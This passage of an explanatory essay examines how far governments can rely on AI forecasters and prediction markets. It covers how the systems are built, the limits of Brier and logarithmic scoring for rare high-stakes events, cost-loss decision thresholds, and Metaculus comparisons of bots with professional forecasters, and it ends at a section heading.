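# Reliability and trust in machine forecasts used for public and high-stakes decisions

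## What machine forecasts are and the argument for relying on them

A machine forecast is a computer system's estimate of how likely a future event is, usually given as a probability. Weather services and health agencies have used such forecasts for decades. More recently, developers have built AI forecasters, which use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, to give probabilities for events such as elections, wars and price changes. The best of them probably now match the best human forecasters on one widely used test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but that doesn't settle whether a government should act on their forecasts.

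Suppose an energy ministry asks an AI forecaster whether a strait that carries much of the country's oil will close to tankers for at least seven days before the end of March. Ten minutes later, the forecaster gives a probability of 12 per cent, with a page of reasons and a long list of sources. Officials can buy extra fuel now and waste the money if the strait stays open, or wait and pay far more if it closes. Mantic, a London startup that sells AI forecasts, used a similar question as its sample query when it launched in August 2025, asking whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz before 2027 (UKTN, *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth with 3m*, 2025). About a year later, Hürriyet Daily News listed the reopening of the strait among the subjects on which startups were selling forecasts.

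A forecast that an event has a 12 per cent chance of happening by March is hard to use, because the chance is too low to plan on but too high to ignore. The outcome will not show whether the forecast was correct, since an event with a 12 per cent chance should happen about one time in eight. Officials can judge the forecast only by what they know of the system that produced it.

### Three sources of machine forecasts

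Some machine forecasts come from models of one kind of data. A weather model starts from measurements of the atmosphere and computes how it will develop, and an epidemic model does something similar with case counts and infection rates. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on a system that the investment firm Bridgewater built for itself, calls this statistical forecasting and contrasts it with judgmental forecasting, which draws on news, reports and past experience. Its example is a firm that wants to predict the future price of a property. Sales of similar buildings will support a decent statistical model. If a newspaper then reports that the building next door has begun to tilt, the expected price clearly falls, but the article is hard to turn into numerical data. The ministry's forecasts about the strait depend mostly on information of this second kind,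 because closures are too rare and too unlike one another to supply a statistical model with data.

AI forecasters make judgmental forecasts. They are usually general-purpose language models with search and some method of combining answers added, and they accept plain-language questions on almost any subject. They also give reasons along with the number, which the Hindustan Times considers useful when someone has to persuade decision-makers.

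Prediction markets are the remaining source. Traders on sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket buy contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar, a market price of 12 cents implies a probability of roughly 12 per cent. Many of the traders are now programs. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting startup Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that his co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate such sites soon. A market price is therefore partly a machine forecast, though no single system produced it and it comes without an explanation. It also exists only for events people want to bet on. Because traders have money at stake, some of them look for gaps between a contract's wording and what an ordinary reader would take it to mean. Astral Codex Ten's *The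 AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives this as a reason to prefer asking an AI forecaster directly.

The sources mix in practice. An AI forecaster can look up a market price or a weather model's output before answering, and the programs that trade on Kalshi may be AI forecasters.

### How an AI forecaster answers a question

Developers withhold some details, but the published accounts agree on the basic design. The language model runs inside an ordinary program, called the scaffold, which takes it through a fixed sequence of steps.

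The work starts with sub-questions. For the strait these might be how often it has closed in the past fifty years, whether nearby navies have moved ships, and what insurers now charge tankers. The system of Cassi, a startup that led the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026, generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and then filters it for relevance and recency, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it. (ForecastBench is the institute's running test of AI systems against Superforecasters, people with a measured record of forecasting far better than most participants in forecasting tournaments.)

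Forecast accuracy depends heavily on search. In Bridgewater's system, each agent, a copy of the model that can issue queries and act on the results, chooses its next query based on what the previous one returned. A report of higher insurance rates, for example, leads to a query about who raised them, and the agent continues until it settles on a probability. When Alur and colleagues removed search in a test on live questions, the system's error grew 3.6-fold, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

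The scaffold runs several agents separately because runs of the same system on the same question produce different forecasts. An agent may miss an important article or use the wrong historical frequency, and language models have some randomness built in. Some developers use models from different companies. In a survey of people who entered bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the prize-winners' systems made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others, and 86 per cent of the winners combined several forecasts.

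The obvious way to combine the forecasts is to average them, and this is hard to beat. Alur and colleagues tried having another language model weigh all the forecasts and produce a final figure, but this was substantially less accurate than the plain average because the model put too much weight on outliers. Giving a supervising agent a narrower job did work. The supervisor looks for points on which the runs disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and only then gives a probability. For example, if one agent finds that the strait has closed twice since 1980 and another finds five closures, the supervisor looks up the number.

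The last step is recalibration. Language models tend to hedge towards 50 per cent; an event that deserves 85 may come out at 60. The usual remedy, Platt scaling, works on the log-odds of the forecast. If *p* is the combined probability and *p′* the corrected one, then

log(*p′* / (1 − *p′*)) = *a* · log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*

with *a* and *b* typically fitted to questions whose outcomes are already known. When *a* is greater than 1 and *b* is zero, the formula pushes every forecast away from 50 per cent. Take *a* = 1.3, a value chosen here only for illustration: an average of 18 per cent becomes 12. The ministry's number could well have started life as 18. Some developers also cap the result, so that the system never gives, for instance, less than 2 per cent. One hallucination or stale article at very high confidence can undo a season of good scores.

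Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to know the chances that a new philanthropic project would end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked FutureSearch's forecasting system a more precise question: how likely was it that the rate of these infections in the United States would halve by 2040? Within two minutes, the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it returned a forecast of 7 per cent, citing 212 sources and using $8 of credit. Its stated reasons were obstacles that would all have to be overcome: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's schedule left little time for trials and approval, people might not bother with a daily nasal spray, and the country does not count colds well enough to verify a halving. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human Superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent,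 depending on how one read the question. The outcome will not be known until 2040.

Eight dollars is at the high end for a machine forecast. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that a forecast in the company's own tests cost about $1, including dozens of searches and page reads. A forecast from human Superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. Building a system can be cheap too. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won Metaculus's main tournament in September 2026 ahead of every human entrant, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. This was possible largely because he, like everyone else, could rent the underlying models. *AI forecasting in 2026* finds that the choice of model mattered more than anything else in the early tournaments, and that a good scaffold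 is worth about nine months of progress in the models.

### Who buys the forecasts

Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds were the quickest to buy because they can move fast on anything that might make money. Mantic co-founder Toby Shevlane said some of the company's customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector.

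Government use of machine forecasts is harder to establish, though the startups want governments as customers. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that Mantic's launch publicity addressed both political and business leaders. Cassi's co-founder Keith Dear used to advise the British Prime Minister, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025), which worked on Cassi's funding round, describes a product for "boards and commanders". The law firm also says Cassi's forecasts beat unaided human judgement by 50 per cent, but both statements are promotional.

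Hürriyet Daily News states that Mantic "has also worked for the British government" but names no department or decision. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), Aaron Rosenberg, an investor who sits on Mantic's board, said that companies and government agencies around the world had shown interest and that some had already integrated its AI. Mantic declined to name its customers. The claim of government use therefore rests on Mantic and its backers, and no British department appears to have confirmed it publicly. The closest official source is the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, in which the head of a Cabinet Office foresight team sketches three possible futures for government analysts over the next five years, including "Prediction Engines". Some public bodies seem to have tried AI forecasters, but how much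 weight any of them has put on a forecast is unknown.

### Scoring terms

Judging how good these systems are requires resolution, which means deciding, under criteria fixed in advance, whether a forecast event occurred. This takes more care than one would expect. For example, it can be unclear whether the strait counts as closed if the navy that controls it lets ships from some countries through. Alexander's question about colds was similarly unclear, since the number of colds could halve without any fall in the number of people who catch one.

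An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so a lower score is better. Here are five invented questions from the ministry's files.

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strait closes for seven days | 12% | No | (0.12 − 0)² = 0.0144 |
| The central bank raises interest rates | 80% | Yes | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.0400 |
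| A ceasefire lasts 90 days | 60% | No | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.3600 |
| An outbreak passes 1,000 cases | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.4900 |
| The governing party wins an election | 90% | Yes | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.0100 |

The gaps add up to 0.9144, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.183. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0. Most of the error comes from the ceasefire and outbreak questions. Differences between good systems are much smaller than those in this table. Recalibration improved the scores of Metaculus's tournament bots on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016, and FutureSearch treats a lasting advantage of 0.01 as substantial.

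The score depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, events it gives an 80 per cent chance happen 80 per cent of the time, and so on. Five questions are too few to check this, because each probability appears only once. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The forecasts in the table show some discrimination, since they averaged 67 per cent for the three events that happened and 36 per cent for the two that did not.

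Forecasts can have one of these properties without the other. A forecaster who gives all five events 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated, since three of the five happened, but the forecasts are useless for telling one event from another. Their Brier score is 0.24. Halving every forecast in the table instead, so that the strait gets 6 per cent and the election 45, keeps the ranking of the events but makes the probabilities far too low. The score worsens to 0.296, which is worse than the score for answering 50 per cent every time.

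Discrimination gets harder the further ahead forecasters look. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, found that Superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not about as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Forecasting researchers often call discrimination "resolution". Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified Superforecasters, uses the term this way in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), where he names calibration and resolution as the two properties of good forecasting.

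### The argument for reliance

The argument for using these forecasts starts from the weakness of the usual alternative, which is expert advice. Experts who advise governments often use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which Tetlock points out can mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and which leave nobody accountable afterwards. An AI forecaster gives a number, has an accuracy score, costs a few dollars, and can update its forecast the next day if the news changes. Proponents therefore argue that officials will do better if they rely on it. Reliance here means letting the forecast change what officials do, such as how much fuel a minister buys, and not just praising the system.

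Getting from a good score to that conclusion takes seven premises.

1. **The score measures what the decision needs.** A Brier score averages over many questions and penalises an error of a given size equally in either direction. The ministry has one decision to make, and an empty fuel reserve would cost it much more than an unused one. There is a rule for setting the probability at which acting pays, the cost-loss rule, and it depends on those costs. Accuracy is a reason to rely on a system only if a better score tends to go with better decisions.

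2. **The record shows real skill.** Since the 12 per cent cannot be checked by itself, officials have to lean on the system's track record, the scored forecasts that it made before the outcomes were known. Luck can produce a good record, and so can easy questions. In a backtest, where a system forecasts events that are already past, a leaked answer can do it as well. None of these would help with the strait.

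3. **The new question resembles the tested ones.** A score is evidence about questions like those that went into it, and the recalibration step also carries over habits learned from old questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from a firm that sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, describes its clients as asking about novel geopolitical situations where data are thin. Alexander ran into the problem himself. When two AI forecasters gave 1 and 2.2 per cent to an AI treaty between the United States and China that his movement was working towards, he decided that the question lay outside what such systems are good at. Without this premise anybody can say that about any unwelcome number, and sometimes they will be right.

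4. **Agreement with other forecasters adds evidence.** A cautious ministry will look for a second opinion, from another AI forecaster, a market price or its own analysts. If that comes back at 11 per cent, officials will feel surer. They should feel surer only to the extent that the second forecast drew on different information or reasoning. Two systems that run on the same model and find the same articles may match for that reason alone.

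5. **Users will weigh the forecast properly.** The number does nothing until somebody acts on it. An official may round 12 per cent down to "no", or set it aside because it conflicts with a colleague's hunch, or follow it without reading the reasons. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the same Harvard meeting that she wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with human judgement and responsibility from there on. That arrangement improves on the machine alone only if the people in it know when to depart from the forecast and when to leave it be.

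6. **Using the forecast will not change the outcome.** Rain falls or stays away whatever the weather service publishes. A strait is different. If the ministry announces the 12 per cent, shipping companies may reroute and allied navies may send escorts, and then the chance of a closure is no longer what it was when the system estimated it. A forecast whose publication or use changes the probability of the event is a self-altering forecast. The argument needs the 12 per cent to remain a fair estimate after officials have used it, or at least needs them to know which way it will move.

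7. **The information behind the forecast is honest.** An AI forecaster works from what its searches return. A government that plans to close the strait has reason to publish reassurance, and one that only wants to frighten its neighbours has reason to do the opposite. Someone who knows that the ministry consults the system could plant articles for it to find. Good scores on questions where nobody was trying to deceive the forecaster say little about its accuracy where somebody is.

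## Why a better accuracy score can mean a worse decision

Choosing the AI forecaster with the better Brier score often leads officials to better decisions. But it can also lead to much worse ones, even when both systems are well calibrated and report their actual estimates. This happens most easily with rare, highly damaging events, which are the ones governments worry about.

### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

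The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose an analyst thinks the strait has a 12 per cent chance of closing and is deciding what number *q* to report. The expected penalty is

0.12 · (1 − *q*)² + 0.88 · *q*² = (*q* − 0.12)² + 0.1056

The last term is fixed. The squared term is zero when the analyst reports 12 per cent and grows as the reported number moves away from that, so the analyst gains nothing by reporting a higher or lower number.

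Some measures that seem reasonable lack this property. If the ministry used the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap, the same analyst would expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 12 per cent and only 0.12 for reporting zero. Analysts would soon learn to report zero for every unlikely event. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a statistics paper on comparing forecasts, says the key benefit of proper rules is that they enforce "honest and careful forecasts". This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

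Well-calibrated forecasters can still differ in what they know. In a tournament at the end of 2024, Metaculus found that its professional forecasters and the best bot were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. A single score has to weight different kinds of error, and the Brier score's weights are not based on the ministry's costs.

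### The cost-loss rule

Those costs enter through a rule that meteorologists have used for decades. Protection costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Going without it costs nothing if the event stays away and *L* if it comes, where *L* is the loss that protection would have avoided. If the probability is *p*, the expected loss from going without is *p* · *L*, so protection pays when

*p* > *C* / *L*

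Suppose the ministry's extra fuel would cost 30 million to buy, store and resell, and would save 400 million if the strait closed. The threshold is 30/400, or 7.5 per cent, so a forecast of 12 per cent is above it and is a reason to buy. If the fuel would save only 200 million, because most of the damage comes from lost exports that no reserve can replace, the threshold rises to 15 per cent and the same forecast is a reason to wait.

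Thresholds for serious hazards tend to be low. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on a machine-learning weather model of that name, puts typical cost-to-loss ratios for severe weather at around 1 to 20 per cent.

### A thousand days and ten floods

Suppose a city decides each morning whether to put up flood barriers. Barriers cost 1 per day and prevent all the damage from a flood, which would otherwise cost 50, so they are worth putting up when the chance of a flood is above a threshold of 2 per cent. Over 1,000 days there are 10 floods.

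Forecaster A gives a 10 per cent chance of flooding on 100 of the days and 0 on the other 900. All 10 floods fall on the 100 days. Forecaster B gives 100 per cent on 3 days, all of which flood, and 0.7 per cent on the remaining 997, which include the other 7 floods. Both are calibrated, since 10 floods in 100 days is 10 per cent and 7 in 997 is 0.7 per cent. Their squared gaps add up as follows:

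A: 10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1² + 900 × 0² = 9.00

B: 3 × 0² + 7 × 0.993² + 990 × 0.007² = 6.95

Dividing by 1,000 gives the Brier scores in this table. The table also shows what the city pays if it follows the 2 per cent rule. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Days protected | Unprotected floods | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.0090 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
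| Forecaster B | 0.0070 | 3 | 7 | 3 + 350 = 353 |
| 1 per cent every day | 0.0099 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| 0 every day | 0.0100 | 0 | 10 | 500 |

B has the better score by more than a fifth, and a city that follows B pays three and a half times as much.

Most of B's advantage comes from the 3 days when it gave a flood a 100 per cent chance and A gave only 10 per cent. Each of those days adds 0.81 to A's total and nothing to B's. But the city would have put up barriers at 10 per cent anyway, so B's higher forecast doesn't change what it does. On the 7 floods that B missed, B's penalty is only about 0.18 per day larger than A's, because 0.7 per cent and 10 per cent are both a long way from 100. Yet the city would put up the barriers at 10 per cent and leave them down at 0.7 per cent.

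B would be the better choice if a flood cost only 2, which would make the threshold 50 per cent. A's forecasts would never trigger protection, so the city would pay 20 with A and 17 with B. In general, A is better for users with thresholds below about 7 per cent, and B is better for all others above that level.

This also explains the Brier scores. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that practically every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted total of the losses from simple decisions about whether to protect, one for each possible threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the weights, which are equal for the Brier score. A Brier score therefore adds up the losses of imaginary users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. About 93 in 100 of these users would do better with B, but the city, like most people who have to prepare for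 disasters, is among the other 7.

### Do real forecasts show the same reversal?

The flood numbers were chosen to make the point, so the effect needs to be checked in real forecasting systems. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared the European weather centre's standard physics-based model with a machine-learning model called ArchesWeatherGen, over Europe for the year 2021. The two had similar overall scores for temperature. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated farmers who protect their crops whenever the forecast makes that the cheaper option, and varied the temperature at which the plants died.

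At 15 days ahead, the machine-learning model gave up to 15 per cent lower costs for farmers with hardy crops and up to 11 per cent higher costs for farmers with sensitive ones. The overall scores did not show either difference. For deciding how much wind power to promise a grid, however, the two models had similar costs as well as similar scores. Raeth and Ludwig attribute this to wind operators making choices across the whole range of wind speeds and paying similar penalties for errors anywhere in it. Average accuracy is a decent guide for such users. Raeth and Ludwig invented the farmers' costs because they could not find a real weather decision with an explicit, written cost function. The percentages therefore show how large the effect can get, not how large it usually is.

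A hospital that chose among four breast cancer risk models by Brier score would have rejected the one best suited to deciding who should get preventive treatment. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer when a woman's estimated risk is high enough, but they disagree on whether that means 1.66, 2 or 3 per cent. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) tested the four models on American screening data. Three had the same Brier score, 0.0263. The fourth, which the researchers had trained with a 2 per cent threshold in mind, scored far worse at 0.0415. Yet it had the lowest losses of the four, by about 18 per cent, between 1.66 and 3 per cent, the only range in which the guidelines differ about treatment.

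### Scoring rare events

The flood table shows another weakness of the Brier score. Someone who forecasts 0 every day provides no information but scores 0.0100, close to the 0.0090 scored by Forecaster A, who saves the city 400. When events are rare, all the scores are near zero, and large differences in usefulness appear only in the third decimal place.

The usual alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also proper. The penalty is −ln(*p*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Suppose a disaster strikes after one forecaster gave it a 1 per cent chance and another gave it 0.1 per cent. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it zero gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

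The logarithmic score gives an imaginary user with threshold *c* a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit as *c* approaches 0 or 100 per cent. A user with a 2 per cent threshold counts nearly 13 times as much as one with a 50 per cent threshold. This weighting reverses the ranking in the flood example. A now averages 0.033 and B 0.042, and lower is still better. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) warns that different proper scores may rank the same systems differently.

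So the logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for comparing forecasts of rare disasters. But it still averages over users whose thresholds differ from the ministry's. Someone with a 30 per cent threshold who chose by logarithmic score would pick A, when they should pick B. In the breast cancer study, the model that did best at the thresholds in use had the worst logarithmic and Brier scores. And because one confident miss can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts, the logarithmic score gives developers a strong reason to stop their systems from giving very low probabilities, even correct ones.

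### How tuning bends the low probabilities

Developers tune their systems to whatever score they expect to be judged on, and this can change the forecasts themselves, most clearly through recalibration. Alur and colleagues multiply the log-odds of every forecast by the square root of 3, about 1.73, a value they took from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their test questions. On one set of ForecastBench questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When they instead fitted the correction to a different set of questions and applied it to this one, the improvement was only a little more than half as large.

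The biggest improvements came from forecasts between 20 and 40 per cent and between 60 and 80 per cent. But the same multiplication applies to every forecast, and it changes low ones drastically.

| Before recalibration | After |
|---|---|
| 30% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.12% |

A city with a 2 per cent threshold would put up its barriers only if the original forecast was above about 9.6 per cent. If language models overstate small risks as much as they hedge in the middle of the range, 0.6 per cent is a better forecast than 5. But if the original 5 per cent was right, changing it to 0.6 worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.002. Over 1,000 such days, the city would face 50 floods without barriers and pay 2,500, when putting up barriers every day would have cost 1,000.

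Caps distort in the opposite direction, since a floor of 2 per cent raises every smaller forecast to 2 per cent. It is unclear whether capping improves tournament scores. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, from autumn 2025, had answers from 39 developers, 29 of them prize-winners, and among the winners capping had a correlation of 0.48 with score. But *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, Metaculus' analysis of the spring 2026 survey, reports a correlation of −0.03 across 41 bots. Pushing forecasts towards the extremes had a correlation of −0.30 with score, though none of the 33 habits that Metaculus tested was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The sample also over-represents prize-winners, because they had to fill in the survey to collect their money.

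The developers' comments are just as mixed. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, one developer advises many of the others to cap their forecasts. Another let a bot go as low as 0.1 per cent and thought this made little difference. A third abandoned fixed adjustments in both directions halfway through the season because they seemed to do more harm than good. Few of them could test any of this properly.

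The floor is a problem for public decisions even if it helps in tournaments. Suppose a ministry is responsible for 1,000 dams, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this year. Emergency work on a dam costs 1 and a failure costs 200, so the work is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.5 per cent. With correct forecasts of 0.1 per cent, the ministry leaves the dams alone and expects one failure, at a cost of 200. With a 2 per cent floor, every dam appears 20 times as dangerous as it is, so the ministry reinforces them all and spends 1,000. The floor also hides dams that do need work, because a dam with a 1.5 per cent risk gets the same 2 per cent forecast as the rest. Yet the floor worsens the system's expected Brier score by just 0.00036 per dam.

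### When calibration holds only on average

A system can be calibrated across all its forecasts but wrong for one kind of question. Suppose a flood forecaster gives a risk of 1.5 per cent on 1,000 days at the coast and 1,000 days inland, and there are 30 floods in all. The forecasts match the overall flood rate, so a calibration chart would look perfect. But 28 of the floods were at the coast and 2 were inland, so the real risks were 2.8 and 0.2 per cent. If barriers cost 1 unit a day and a flood without them costs 50, barriers are worth putting up only when the risk is above 2 per cent, so neither place uses them. The coast's floods cost 1,400 units, while barriers every day would have cost 1,000.

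Separating the two places would improve the Brier score by only 0.00017, which is too little to show on a leaderboard. Raeth and Ludwig found a real pattern of this kind in their forecasts of dangerous heat. The machine-learning model did better relative to its rival around the Mediterranean than in central Europe, but averaging over the whole map hid this difference.

An AI forecaster that answers questions on all topics has many such subgroups. Overstated risks in sports questions could cancel out understated risks in questions about wars, and the overall calibration chart would still look fine. A ministry that asks only about wars therefore needs to see how well calibrated the forecaster is on those questions.

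### Can users just apply their own thresholds?

Defenders of the Brier score have a good reply to much of this: the forecaster should supply a calibrated probability and leave it to the user to know the costs. A city that acts at a 2 per cent probability and a shop that acts at 50 per cent can then use the same forecast, so they don't need separate systems.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Flores and colleagues restate the standard proof that acting whenever the probability exceeds *C*/*L* is the best way to use calibrated forecasts. On average, a user who does this can't end up worse off than one who ignores the forecasts. Even B, the worse choice for the city, cuts the city's costs from 500 to 353. A ministry that has only one forecaster available, and good reason to think it is calibrated on the questions at hand, should use it and set its own threshold.

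But the reply does not help anyone choose between forecasters. A and B were both calibrated, and the city used the correct threshold for each, yet it paid 100 with one and 353 with the other. To choose well, the city has to compare them at thresholds like its own.

This is possible without knowing the threshold exactly. Medical statisticians led by Melissa Assel argued in 2017 that the Brier score was unfit for judging clinical tests because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues accept this criticism and propose averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds. They raise every forecast below the range to its lower end and reduce every forecast above it to its upper end. They then compute the Brier score, subtract the score a perfect forecaster would get under the same treatment, and divide by the width of the range. With a range of 1 to 5 per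 cent, A scores 0.0054 and B 0.0136, which ranks them correctly for the city. A forecaster judged on this score alone has no reason to distinguish 6 per cent from 60, so officials should use it to choose a system and leave the developer to train on a broader score.

It also requires officials to state what they are trying to avoid and how much avoiding it is worth. Energy ministries can put a price on fuel, but a health ministry would have to weigh deaths against school closures, and may prefer not to write the ratio down. Other users cannot know their ratio yet. Jewson points out in *The problem with the Brier score* that many people must choose a forecast provider before they know what decisions they will face, and have no time to switch once they find out. They have to use some average over thresholds, and it is sensible to pick one that gives more weight to the kinds of decision they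 expect.

Even with the right system and a known threshold, a decision-maker may need more than a single probability. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, argues that using forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones, because decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so. The cost-loss rule covers only the choice between protecting and not protecting. A ministry that could also send escorts, ration fuel or negotiate needs to know how each option would change the probability.

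The reply depends most on the forecasts being calibrated near the user's threshold, which is hard to check when that threshold is low. If a system gives each of 100 unrelated events a 2 per cent chance, and those probabilities are exactly right, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the events happens. An official who saw none of them happen could not tell whether the system was sound or had been exaggerating the risk.

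## What a track record can and cannot prove

A system that understates risks can also have a perfect record. Suppose an AI forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, and none of them happens. If the real chance of each was 3 per cent, there was still about a 5 per cent chance that none would happen (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Under a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, an event that has not happened in *n* independent cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The city with the flood barriers, which should act at a 2 per cent risk, would need about 150 low forecasts to pass without a flood before it could be confident that the real risk on such days was below 2 per cent.

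Forecasts further from zero are not much easier to check. If the ministry's forecaster gave 100 events a 12 per cent chance each and 12 of them happened, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 6 to 20 per cent. That range includes the ministry's threshold for buying fuel, which was 7.5 per cent. The events also have to be unrelated, and a hundred questions about the same war may all depend on whether one ceasefire holds.

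Officials will rarely have that many cases at the probability they care about, but they can compare a system's whole record with that of good human forecasters.

### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

The most careful of these comparisons is probably the series Metaculus has run since 2024. According to Metaculus, 173 bots in the spring 2026 round forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus picks for their records and for explaining their reasoning well, answered a random 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that time and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

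Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it had chosen by their results on the other questions. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky there.

The comparison uses a logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team gets

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

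so zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 60 per cent, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 49 per cent, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it just over 59.

The latest round ended in the summer, and Metaculus's research engineer, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported it on 1 December.

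| Round | Bot team's average score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, assuming about 100 questions. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer score is weaker evidence that the teams are close, even though it is closer to zero.

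The bots have clearly improved. Their score rose by 18.8 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 (interval roughly 9 to 28), which is too much to attribute to a lucky set of questions. Before that there was no visible trend, and Metaculus notes that the true score could have been −15 in all four of the early rounds. As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals around mid-2027. That projection was based on single models with a standard prompt, and the best bots do much more than that.

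The spring average also doesn't show how often each team won or by how much. The professionals had the better score on 64 per cent of the questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, the chance of the professionals winning that many would have been less than 1 per cent. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions, at −2.51, and ahead on numerical ones, at 3.47. The ministry's question about the strait is a yes-or-no question, but Metaculus warns that these subsamples are too small to conclude much from.

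### "Not distinguishable" does not mean "equal"

The spring interval includes zero, so the teams may be equally accurate. But the professionals may be almost 5 points better, or the bots more than 2 points better. Metaculus warns against calling the result a tie.

On a short enough test, almost any forecaster is indistinguishable from the best. With 10 questions instead of 99, the spring interval would have extended about 13 points on either side of the score. A bot team that scored −10 would then also have been "not distinguishable" from the professionals.

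Showing that two forecasters are equally good for practical purposes takes a different kind of test. Evaluators have to decide in advance how big a difference would matter, then collect enough questions for the whole interval to fit inside that margin. The interval for the spring result stops at −4.87, so the result just passes if the ministry would accept a system up to 5 points worse than professionals, but fails if it would accept only 2.

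The same interval shows how many questions it would take to settle whether a gap of 1.25 is real. The interval extends 3.62 points either side of the score, and its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To exclude zero it has to extend less than 1.25 points, which requires

99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions

Even that many questions might not be enough. If the true gap is exactly 1.25, chance will make the measured gap smaller than that about half the time, and the interval will include zero again. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. That requires about twice as many questions ((2.8 / 1.96)² ≈ 2), or roughly 1,700. At 99 questions a round and three rounds a year, collecting them would take almost six years.

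A gap of 1.25 points would hardly matter to the ministry, since it is about the difference between 60 per cent and 59. The data don't rule out larger gaps, which might matter. Testing for those would take fewer questions, and about 390 would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 2.6 points.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

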